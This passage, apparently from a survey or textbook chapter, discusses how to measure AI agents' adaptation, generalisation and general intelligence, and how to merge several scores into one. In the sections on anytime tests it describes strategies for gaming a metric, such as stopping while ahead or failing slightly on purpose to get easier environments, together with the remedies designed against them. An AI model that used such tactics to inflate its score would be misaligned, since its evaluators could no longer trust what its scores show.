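Another option is to compare an agent with itself. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) run each AI system twice on a series of related problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, and its reward is the share of its query budget that it leaves unused. The *gain* is the difference in reward between the two runs. They normalise it by dividing by the system's headroom,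 which is the maximum reward minus its reward without experience.

Gain and total reward can differ considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a normalised gain of 18.2% but a normalised reward of only 3.5%. With its whole history in context instead, the same model did better on both, at 25.4% and 22.3%. Gain is the better measure of adaptation because it excludes what the system could already do, but dividing by headroom makes it unreliable when the starting score is near the maximum. For a system that already scores 0.98 out of 1, a random fluctuation of 0.01 is half the headroom.

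### Agents that stop while they are ahead

So far every agent has had the same number of trials. If agents get the same amount of time instead, faster agents can complete more trials, and agents can choose when to act. Hernández-Orallo uses the example of students who have half an hour to do as many exercises as they can to illustrate the problem.

| Student | Exercises attempted | Correct | Average |
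|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.01 |

The total ranks the fourth student, who answers at random, first. Hernández-Orallo argues that any formula that keeps rewarding speed has this flaw, because a fast enough guesser will always win. The average removes that advantage but creates an incentive to stop.

Suppose each reward is either +1 or −1 and random behaviour earns 0 on average. An agent that learns nothing can still expect to score above 0 if it acts at random until its average reward is positive and then does nothing for the rest of the test. Half the time it earns +1 on its first action and keeps an average of 1. According to Hernández-Orallo, this strategy has an expected score of 0.58.

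His remedy is to discard an agent's most recent actions if it stops acting. If the agent has made n actions, the last of them at time t_last, and the test has run for time T, only the first

n* = n·(t_last / T), rounded down,

actions count towards the average. Imagine an agent that gets −1, +1 and +1 in the first minute and then stops with an average of 0.33. After a minute and a half, only its first two rewards count and its average is 0. After three minutes, only the −1 is left. This works because an agent that stops the first time it gets ahead was never ahead before, so shortening its record can't leave a positive average. Hernández-Orallo proves that a random agent can't keep a positive score in the long run by stopping.

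Under this remedy, an agent still benefits from waiting whenever its current score is higher than the score it expects after its next action. Hernández-Orallo shows that no timing strategy is best in every environment, and concludes that the measurer has to accept timing as part of an agent's behaviour. The remedy also penalises an agent that takes longer and longer over its decisions, and the penalty is severe if the time per decision grows exponentially.

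It can also be unfair to honest learners. If A completes 20 trials in 15 minutes and is still thinking about the next one when the test ends at 20 minutes, only its first 15 trials count and its average falls from 0.44 to 0.39. C would still score 0.80, because all its trials are equally good. Learners lose more because their latest trials are usually their best.

### The anytime intelligence test

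In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test that an examiner can give to any agent, whether a person, an ape or a program, without knowing in advance how capable or fast it is. They call it an *anytime* test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which should become more accurate the longer the test runs.

Every environment must be *balanced*, meaning that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a random agent earns 0 on average. In one example, the agent moves around a grid with two objects, Good and Evil. Its reward is 1/(distance to Good + 1) minus 1/(distance to Evil + 1). An agent on the same square as Good and five squares from Evil gets 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Good and Evil are interchangeable apart from the sign of the reward, so random movement earns 0 on average. The agent must also always be able to affect its future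 rewards, which rules out dead ends.

The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time slot to one microsecond. Complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, with a penalty for slow programs.
2. Pick an unused environment at about the current level. If none is left, raise the level by 1.
3. Let the agent act until the time slot ends, and record its average reward.
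4. Multiply the level by (1 + reward/2). An agent at level 10 that earns 0.4 moves up to level 12, and one that earns −0.4 moves down to level 8.
5. Make the next time slot half as long again, and return to step 2.
6. When the examiner stops the test, average the rewards from all the environments used.

Linking the level to the reward prevents a simple form of cheating. Otherwise an agent could do well in easy environments, fail very slightly to get sent back to them, and repeat. With the link, a large drop in level requires large negative rewards, which lower the final score.

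The growing time slots let the test reach the agent's own speed, but they strongly favour fast agents. The first 35 slots are all shorter than a second, so someone who needs a second for each action can't act in any of them and scores 0 each time. After 20 minutes the test has used only about 50 environments, and a person who earned perfect rewards in all the rest would score about 0.3. After a day the maximum would still be only about 0.4, whereas a program that also earned perfect rewards but acted within a microsecond would score 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe correctly say that speed matters less as the test gets longer, but its effect fades very slowly.

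They do allow a longer first slot when the examiner knows something about the agent, and offer a second version that counts actions instead of time. If an agent does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one, it is probably intelligent but slow. That comparison seems more useful than the timed score alone. In *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence*, the environment can instead change while the agent is still computing, so the reward already reflects any loss from slow thinking.

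It is also unclear how agents would score in a very long test. An agent that reaches the limit of its ability will move up and down around the complexity level where it breaks even, which should pull its average reward towards 0. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect capable agents to keep earning positive rewards, because complex environments usually contain simple patterns to exploit, but they had not confirmed this for their measure of complexity.

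Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tested a simplified version with a fixed set of seven environments and no account of speed. Twenty people from a university department averaged 0.237, and Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, averaged 0.259, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had tuned Q-learning for this type of environment, which helped it. But they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the tests were probably not general enough. They mainly blamed the choice of environments, which favoured simple patterns and left little room for social skills or for building on earlier knowledge.

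## Generalisation: how far the competence extends

A learning curve describes an agent's performance in one environment. To find out whether A's quick start or B's high final level would carry over to another maze, or to a different kind of task, we have to test the agents there. Researchers use the word *generalisation* for several different tests of this sort, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

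### Three kinds of generalisation

The narrowest kind is generalisation to new cases within one environment. Hoppmann and Scholz use the example of a program that learns to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its developers train it on 80% of the pictures and keep the rest back for checking. The usual measure is

gap = performance on practised cases − performance on new cases

If the program labels 98% of the practised pictures correctly and 91% of the new ones, the gap is 7 percentage points. A large gap suggests that the program has memorised the practised pictures. Neither set included horses, so even a small gap doesn't show that the program could tell a cat from a horse.

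A broader kind is generalisation to new environments of a known family. For example, an agent might practise on mazes with many layouts and then enter one with a new layout. A *held-out environment* is a test environment that the agent did not meet in training, although its developers may know it well. For an agent that gets no practice in the new environments, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the gap as

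GenGap(π) = R(π, training environments) − R(π, test environments)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and R is its expected reward. If the agent does learn during the test, we can instead use its average reward over a fixed horizon, which takes the whole learning curve into account. Either way, the gap means little without the level of performance, because an agent that scores 0.1 everywhere has a gap of 0.

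Hoppmann and Scholz also define a *meta-generalisation error* for systems that have trained on many tasks to learn new ones faster. It is the performance gap between practised and new cases within new tasks, minus the same gap within the training tasks. If the first gap is 0.20 and the second 0.05, the error is 0.15, which suggests the system's preparation fits the training tasks too closely. The measure can also mislead, because a system that learns nothing in the new tasks does equally badly on practised and new cases. Its gap there is 0 and its error is −0.05, which looks better than perfect generalisation.

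The broadest kind is generalisation to environments that neither the agent nor its developers foresaw. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argue in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that general-purpose AI needs this ability because its developers can't fully know what situations it will face. Hoppmann and Scholz recommend calculating all the usual measures on tasks outside the training distribution. That is a sensible start, but developers can pick such tasks with their own system in mind. A stricter measure is the gap between an agent's performance in familiar environments and its performance in ones that outsiders wrote and kept secret.

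It can be hard to say what counts as unfamiliar. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports tests of a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games through a keyboard and mouse. In the games it had trained on, every test started from a saved position that was not in the training data, but the menus, maps and items were the same. The team therefore also tested it in games it had never played, including Minecraft. But the agent is built on the language model Gemini, and the internet has a great deal of material about Minecraft, so the agent already knew about the game before playing it.

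### Three agents in three environments

Suppose A, B and C each spend 200 trials in two more environments with the same reward scale of 0 to 1. A repeats its learning curve in both. B repeats its curve in the second environment but stays at 0.1 in the third. C stays at 0.1 in both. Their average rewards are as follows.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
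| A | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The agents rank C, B, A in the first environment alone, but A, B, C on the plain average. In the new results, C twice made no progress in 200 trials, so it looks much more like a lookup table than a gifted learner.

If we take the first environment as the familiar one, the gap between it and the average of the other two is 0 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.70 for C. A's gap is 0 because its ability to learn carries over from one environment to the next. It starts from 0.1 every time, so it isn't carrying over any knowledge.

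A test that allowed only one trial per environment would miss this. A and B would both score 0.1 everywhere, and C would come first with an average of 0.33. So to measure how far the ability to become competent extends, we have to give the agent time to learn in each held-out environment.

The ranking also depends on each environment's weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, B scores 0.677 and passes A, which still scores 0.670. C scores 0.52. B beats A whenever the third environment has less than about 11% of the weight, and C beats both whenever the first has more than about 92%.

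If we know how often an agent will meet each environment, we can use those frequencies as weights. Otherwise we need another justification for the weights. Universal intelligence gives simpler environments more weight, and skill-acquisition efficiency takes into account how far a task goes beyond what the agent has already met.

### Capability and generality

An average doesn't show how an agent's successes are distributed. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives an example of two agents that both average 0.8 over five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each task, while the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. The first seems more general, and its scores vary less. But low variance is a good sign of generality only if the tasks are equally hard. When difficulty varies, we should expect any agent with limited ability to do well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones.

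In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call an agent fully general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty, regardless of how high that level is.

Let ψ(h) be the agent's average success, from 0 to 1, on problems of difficulty h. *Capability* is the area under this curve:

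Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh

To see how the area is distributed, they weight each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫h·ψ(h) dh

*Spread* is then

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and *generality* is 1/S. The spread is 0 if the agent always succeeds up to a certain difficulty and always fails beyond it. It grows as the agent fails more easy problems and solves more hard ones. Three agents with the same capability illustrate the difference.

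| Pattern of success | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always up to difficulty 5, never beyond | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the time up to difficulty 10, never beyond | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Only between difficulties 5 and 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For the second agent, Ψ is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and M is 0.5 × 50 = 25, so S = √(50 − 25) = 5. We can predict the first agent's results perfectly from the difficulty of a problem, but for the second agent, knowing the difficulty doesn't help at all when it is below 10.

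Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to existing data and found that capability and generality often diverged. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had very high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series of that type but failed on easy series of other types. Among 496 people solving mazes, the correlation between capability and a normalised version of generality was only 0.03. In an object-recognition test with people, macaques and neural networks, it was 0.92, although the narrow range of difficulties in that experiment may explain the high correlation.

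The metric's main weakness is that its conclusions can change with the measure of difficulty it uses. The study included 419 programs that sorted flowers into three species. When a flower's difficulty was defined as the share of the ten most similar flowers that belong to another species, more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. When difficulty was defined as the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the correlation was +0.11. The most capable program was a neural network under the first definition and a linear classifier under the second.

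The invented agents show how much this can matter. If each of the three environments counts as one unit of difficulty and average reward counts as success, capability is about 2.0 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.0 for C, whatever the order. If environment 1 is the easiest and environment 3 the hardest, generality is 0.71 for A, 1.02 for B and 1.29 for C. If the order is reversed, A's generality is still 0.71, but B's falls to 0.53 and C's to 0.54. So C is the most general of the three if the environment it does well in is the easiest. The definition is meant to allow this, since a system that can do only simple things may still be general, but few people would describe C as general.

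Generality in this sense also differs from generalisation, since a program that had memorised the answer to every easy problem would have infinite generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mostly measured skills that their subjects already had. They suggest the metric could apply to learning, with difficulty depending on how much exploration and teaching a task requires, but leave this to future research.

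### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on learning in held-out tasks. The team trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, some objects, a goal and a set of rules. A rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and gets reward only while the goal is satisfied. Some of the rules can be hidden, and the agent then has to experiment to discover them.

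A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory. In training, AdA had one to six trials at each task. The software picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at that stage, which worked much better than picking them at random. During the test, AdA's parameters stayed fixed, so any improvement from trial to trial had to come from its memory.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, and on 30 tasks it wrote by hand to cover different kinds of adaptation. None of these tasks was in the training set. The score for each task was AdA's reward in the last trial divided by the reward of a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. The score with a single trial measured generalisation without practice, and the improvement with more trials measured adaptation.

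AdA improved on more than 80% of the 1,000 tasks when it had more trials, up to a maximum of 13. The biggest gain usually came from adding a second trial. In one handwritten task, AdA spent its early trials trying combinations of objects. Once it found the solution, it collected the right objects more and more efficiently, and after eight trials it did nearly as well as the copy with further training.

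On the 30 handwritten tasks, both AdA and human players improved with practice. AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few trials. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable, because the human players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. The team therefore also divided each group's scores by its own maximum, to compare only the shapes of the curves.

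People and AdA both adapted on most of the tasks. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that people couldn't, probably because those tasks required very precise control.

This is strong evidence that AdA generalises within a known family of tasks. The handwritten tasks are a somewhat harder test than the sampled ones, but they use the same objects and rule language, and the people who wrote them also built the agent. The failure with the tool suggests that AdA's ability to learn weakens towards the edge of its training distribution. The experiment does not show that AdA could learn tasks outside XLand.

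The comparison shows how fast AdA and the human players each adapt after their own preparation. It does not show that AdA learns as efficiently as a person overall, because AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at the simulator's normal speed. The human players had a lifetime of experience, but not of XLand.

The team's further experiments suggest that the ability came partly from the number of training tasks and the length of practice on each. Increasing the number of available training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion raised scores on held-out tasks, most of all on those where the agent did worst. An agent that had trained with at most six trials per task stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the team raised the maximum to 24 trials and extended the memory, the agent kept adapting over sessions of more than half an hour.

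Hoppmann and Scholz still described AdA in May 2026 as the state of the art in meta-learning from rewards. AdA trained only on tasks from its environment generator. The agent in the later *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) depends less on ready-made tasks because it prepares by setting itself goals. *METTA* (2026) tests its agent on whole families of tasks that were absent from training, and reports a success rate up to about 40 percentage points above those of competing methods.

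SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in held-out commercial games. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, while its predecessor managed only two types of task. For comparison, the team recruited people who had never played the games. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled tasks from the Viking game ASKA. The team concluded that SIMA 2's initial generalisation was approaching that of a first-time human player, but warned against reading too much into the comparison because people and the agent failed in different ways.

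The comparison also had to exclude most of the human learning. The team found that people understood a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners. Those first tasks are the most interesting part for measuring adaptation. In a separate experiment, SIMA 2 improved in ASKA by training on its own attempts, which Gemini scored from 0 to 100. It eventually passed the success threshold of 50 on the full set of tasks, and in some cases beat recorded human attempts. But this took repeated rounds of retraining, so it doesn't show whether SIMA 2 can learn within a few tasks as people do.

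SIMA Team also tried the agent in photorealistic worlds that the model Genie 3 generated on request. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) has since introduced a successor with more advanced physics. Each of these models can generate a practically endless number of new environments, but even an agent that did well in thousands of them would have shown competence only in the family of environments that one model generates.

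### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

People who doubt that any agent can be general often cite the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known versions in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorems show that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

Suppose there are three doors, each of which may or may not have food behind it. An agent opens two and has to guess what is behind the third. Whatever it finds, two of the eight possible arrangements remain, one with food behind the third door and one without. If all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time. The same holds for any problem with two possible answers per case, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives the general result that every learner averages exactly 50% on unseen cases.

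*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem by comparing a general-purpose method, which does moderately well on all kinds of problems, with specialised methods, which do very well on some and badly on others. Averaged over all possible problems, they perform equally well. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that definitions of advanced AI can't claim true generality.

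The argument works if "general" means doing better than other methods across all conceivable problems, counted equally. But the theorem doesn't establish which problems are likely. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) stresses that the uniform distribution over problems is only a tool for proving other results, not a recommendation.

A uniform distribution is also a strange assumption about the world. If we write an environment as a string of zeros and ones, a regular environment is one that a much shorter string can describe. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* includes the standard result that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings can be shortened by k or more digits. For k = 20, that is about one in 524,000. So when all strings are equally likely, nearly every environment is noise, and learning doesn't help because an agent can't use its experience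 to predict what comes next.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all methods that search for the option with the best score tie. On a finite set of problems, this happens if and only if every problem is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which score belongs to which option in any problem gives a problem that is also in the set. They conclude that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. If a room is comfortable at 20 degrees, for instance, it will be nearly as comfortable at 21, and a thermostat can exploit that. No thermostat faces a shuffled version in which 20 degrees is pleasant, 21 unbearable and 35 ideal. The paper also extends the theorem to cases where some problems are more likely than others.

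So A can still be a better learner than B in the environments that actually occur, but the theorem shows that any such claim depends on an assumption about which environments those are. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that learning provably works if we assume a general bias towards structured environments. The obvious reason to assume this is that the world has been structured so far, but relying on that is itself an inference from past experience, as David Hume argued. Researchers who report a score should therefore also state the distribution of environments it is based on.

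### Sampling environments instead of listing them

Chen makes a more practical objection, that nobody can list every environment. He is responding to Gamez's proposal to add up an agent's results over all *umwelts*, meaning the environments in which it might find itself. Gamez has a good reason for proposing this, since a history teacher may be brilliant on historical questions and poor at physics, but the total requires scores from environments that nobody has tried.

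This is a good objection to a sum over all environments, but not to a claim about a declared distribution, because a random sample can estimate an average. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average over n randomly chosen environments is at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 environments and about 0.016 for 1,000. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of environments, so it was reasonable for DeepMind to test AdA on 1,000 tasks out of more than 10^40.

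Bieger and colleagues similarly suggest averaging an agent's learning over a class of environments to predict how it would learn a new task with broadly the same properties. They add that this works only if the scores are on a common scale and account for each task's size and complexity.

Sampling still requires many environments to compare agents with similar averages. Suppose 60% of environments are like the first in the example, 30% like the second and 10% like the third. B's true average is then 0.007 higher than A's, and we would need about 2,800 environments for that difference to be twice its standard error. A sample can also miss rare failures. If an agent fails completely in 1% of environments, a test of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

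Chen's objection stands for environments that nobody foresaw, because nobody can declare a distribution over them. The best substitute is probably to have several groups of outsiders write environments independently and keep them secret until the test. If an agent learns well in all of them, that is good evidence that it would learn well in other environments those groups might write, and weaker evidence that it would do so in any others.

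## Ways of merging the three into one number

Sometimes we can tell which of two agents is better from their separate scores for speed, quality and generalisation. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Any sensible rule for merging the scores then ranks the dominant agent higher, whatever weights the rule uses.

Dominance settles few comparisons. If the three measures were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen agents would dominate the other a quarter of the time. With ten unrelated measures, this would happen in about one pair in 500. Dominance is more common if agents that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others.

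In the invented example, none of the three agents dominates another. In the first environment, C beats A on speed (with a threshold of 0.6) and on average reward, but A does far better in the other two environments. To rank A and C, we have to decide how far speed and quality can make up for poor generalisation.

### Three rules and two profiles

Suppose agent X scores 0.9 for speed, 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for generalisation, while agent Y scores 0.6 on all three. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by three, puts X ahead by 0.67 to 0.60. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the cube root, puts Y ahead by 0.60 to 0.55. The minimum puts Y ahead by 0.6 to 0.2.

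The rules give different results because they vary in how much a strength can make up for a weakness. With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on any measure offsets a loss of 0.1 on any other. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026), which is about measuring national wellbeing, calls this full substitutability and points out that a country with uneven results can score as well as a balanced one.

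With the geometric mean, the relative value of a gain in each score depends on the current scores. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, merges three quality scores this way and shows that a small increase in a score D raises the mean by mean/(3D) per unit of increase. For X, a small gain in generalisation is therefore worth 4.5 times as much as the same gain in speed.

With the minimum, X would stay at 0.2 even if its speed and quality were perfect. *VAHBench* rejects the minimum because it ignores every improvement outside the weakest area. For the same reason, the minimum can give two agents the same score when one dominates the other, such as X and an agent that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2.

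All three rules belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + s₃^p) / 3)^(1/p)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three scores, and p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. The rule gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. X scores higher than Y whenever p is above about 0.41.

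The ranking also depends on the weights. With a weighted arithmetic mean, X beats Y as long as generalisation has less than about 43% of the weight. With a weighted geometric mean, the limit is about 27%. So someone who wanted X to win could choose the stricter geometric mean and still get that result by giving generalisation a low enough weight.

The best rule depends on how people will use the agent. If they can keep X in familiar environments, its poor generalisation matters little, and it seems reasonable to let its strengths compensate. A rule closer to the minimum makes more sense if every job will involve unfamiliar environments, because the agent will then need all three abilities at once.

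### What the scales permit

Now suppose someone reports speed in a different unit, so that both agents' speed scores are a tenth as large.

| Rule | X before | Y before | X after | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Y now ranks first by arithmetic mean and X ranks first by minimum, although neither agent has changed. The ranking by geometric mean stays the same because the new unit divides both agents' geometric means by the same number.

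The unit can also change by accident. Suppose each agent's speed score is its speed relative to the fastest agent in the comparison. Adding an agent ten times as fast as the previous fastest reduces the speed scores of X and Y to a tenth of what they were. The arithmetic mean then reverses the order of X and Y, although neither has changed.

Multiplying the weight on speed by ten would restore the original order. A weight is therefore an exchange rate between units, and "speed counts for a third" means little until we know how the measurer scales speed. Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a gain of 0.05 on a legal test need not represent as much improvement as a gain of 0.05 on a mathematical one. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. If agents' speed scores range from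 0.1 to 0.9 and their quality scores only from 0.70 to 0.75, speed will decide nearly every comparison.

The geometric mean has a different weakness. It depends on where each scale has its zero. Suppose random behaviour scores 0.4 for quality, and the measurer subtracts this from both agents' quality scores. X's quality falls to 0.5 and Y's to 0.2, and X now leads on the geometric mean by 0.45 to 0.42. X's lead on the arithmetic mean does not change.

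| Rule | What the scales must provide | Changes that never affect the order |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | An order on each measure | Stretching any scale, if its order stays the same |
| Minimum | Levels that are comparable between measures | Stretching all the scales in the same way |
| Arithmetic mean | Equal steps, in units that are comparable between measures | Moving the zero of any scale |
| Geometric mean | A true zero on every measure | Changing the unit of any scale |

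Speed can have the natural zero that the geometric mean requires. If we define it as 1 divided by the time to threshold, an agent that never reaches the threshold has a speed of zero. Average reward has no natural zero, because a designer can add a point to every round. A generalisation gap is best at zero, so we would have to convert it into something like 1 − gap, whose zero is only a convention. The geometric mean is therefore not clearly justified for merging these three measures, even though it is the only one of the three means that always ranks agents the same way when a measure's unit changes.

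The geometric mean is more convincing for combining times from several environments. Suppose one agent reaches the threshold after 10 trials in one environment and 100 in another, while a second agent needs 40 in both. The first agent averages 55 trials and the second 40, so the second looks faster. But if we average their speeds, 1/T, the first looks more than twice as fast. The geometric mean ranks the first agent as faster whether we apply it to times or speeds.

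### Environments as voters

Averaging rewards across environments treats a reward of 0.1 in a maze as equal to 0.1 in a card game. Someone who doubts that they are equal could instead rank the agents by reward within each environment, then combine the rankings as in an election where each voter ranks the candidates.

A small change in the invented agents' scores would make a majority vote across the environments produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The agents rank C, B, A in the first environment and B, A, C in the second. In the third, A comes first and B and C tie at 0.10. If C scored 0.11 there instead, C would beat B in two of the three environments, B would beat A in two, and A would beat C in two. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

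In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions, which for agents and environments are as follows:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces an overall ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If one agent beats another in every environment, it ranks higher overall.
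- The overall order of two agents depends only on how each environment ranks those two.
- No single environment is a dictator, meaning that its strict preferences always prevail.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule can meet all five conditions if there are at least three agents and at least two, but finitely many, environments. The same applies if we treat speed, quality and generalisation as the voters and know only how the agents rank on each.

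*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) avoids the theorem by using infinitely many environments. It compares two agents by treating each environment as a voter, whose vote is that the first is more intelligent, that the second is, or that they are equal. An *ultrafilter* determines which sets of environments count as winning majorities. The empty set never wins, adding environments to a winning set leaves it winning, the overlap of two winning sets also wins, and if a set doesn't win, the environments outside it do.

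Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the overlap of two winning sets must also be a winning set. If A beats B in one winning set and B beats C in another, A is certain to beat C only in the environments that belong to both. If that overlap were not a winning set, C could still beat A overall, which would make the ranking circular.

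With finitely many environments, taking overlaps always leads to one environment that wins by itself, which makes it a dictator. Alexander shows that a dictator would be a bad measure of intelligence because, for any agent in any single deterministic environment, another agent could earn the same reward by repeating the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. With infinitely many environments, some ultrafilters have no dictator, and these are called free ultrafilters.

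Free ultrafilters are useful for proving theorems. For example, Alexander considers teams that follow one member's strategy if the first observation is even and the other's if it is odd. If each member of one team is more intelligent than its counterpart in another, the first team is more intelligent too. This can fail when we add up rewards, because each member's higher total may come from environments where the team follows the other member.

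Free ultrafilters are no use for testing actual agents. Mathematicians can prove that they exist, but nobody can specify one. Results from a finite set of environments also never decide the ranking, so agent A could beat agent B in every environment anyone ever tests and still rank lower. The comparison also ignores how much an agent wins by. Alexander defends this by pointing out that any environment has a copy with all its rewards multiplied by 10,000. That is a good argument against taking raw rewards at face value, but ignoring margins altogether loses a lot of information.

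For example, B beats A by 0.07 in each of two invented environments, while A wins the third by 0.57. A majority vote puts B ahead, but the plain average puts A ahead, which seems more sensible if the rewards are comparable.

The average avoids Arrow's theorem by using the sizes of the rewards as well as the rankings. It violates the theorem's independence condition, the fourth in the list, because the overall order of A and B can change when their margins change, even if every environment still ranks them the same way. It satisfies a weaker version of the condition, since the order of A and B depends only on their own scores, unless those scores are normalised against other agents. The average also assumes that rewards from different environments are comparable.

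Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen replied that comparable measurements of welfare may be justified when the aim is to evaluate welfare rather than to count votes. Sen's position seems to suit intelligence tests better, because they also evaluate something, but the measurer still has to justify the common scale. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues instead that the independence condition is unjustifiably strong.

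### A dispute over the AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues) divides human-level intelligence into ten areas, such as mathematics, reasoning and vision, and weights each at 10%. The total is an arithmetic mean, and 100% represents the abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored 0% for storing new long-term memories.

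In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that the average lets strong areas make up for the complete absence of an essential ability. He argues that human abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory, and that the weakest part often limits a complex system. He instead calculates the power mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
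|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over p | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's arithmetic mean here is one point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues' total. Fourati's measure gives X 0.54 and Y 0.60, so it ranks the balanced agent higher.

Both sides agree that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4. It dominates GPT-4, meaning that it scored at least as well in all ten areas and better in seven. The two sides disagree about how far GPT-5 is from 100%, which dominance can't determine.

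Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the objection. They warn that their total "could be misleading" because a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be seriously impaired, so they recommend also reporting the score in each area. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

Fourati's measure has a serious problem with zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which measures how efficiently organisations use AI, does something similar with one billionth, and describes the effect on other scores as negligible. But the choice of value is arbitrary, and it can greatly affect the result for a profile that contains a zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 16% with Fourati's one millionth, but would have been about 8% with one billionth and about 39% with 1%.

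The same problem exaggerates small improvements. Fourati considers a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. The higher score would raise the arithmetic mean by 3 points and the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. More than half of the increase in the geometric mean would come from the first percentage point of memory storage.

The results also depend on how finely the areas are divided. GPT-5 got 70% for reasoning under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring. When Fourati merged the parts of that area with a weighted geometric mean, the score fell to 19%, mostly because GPT-5 scored zero on the 1% "Adaptation" component.

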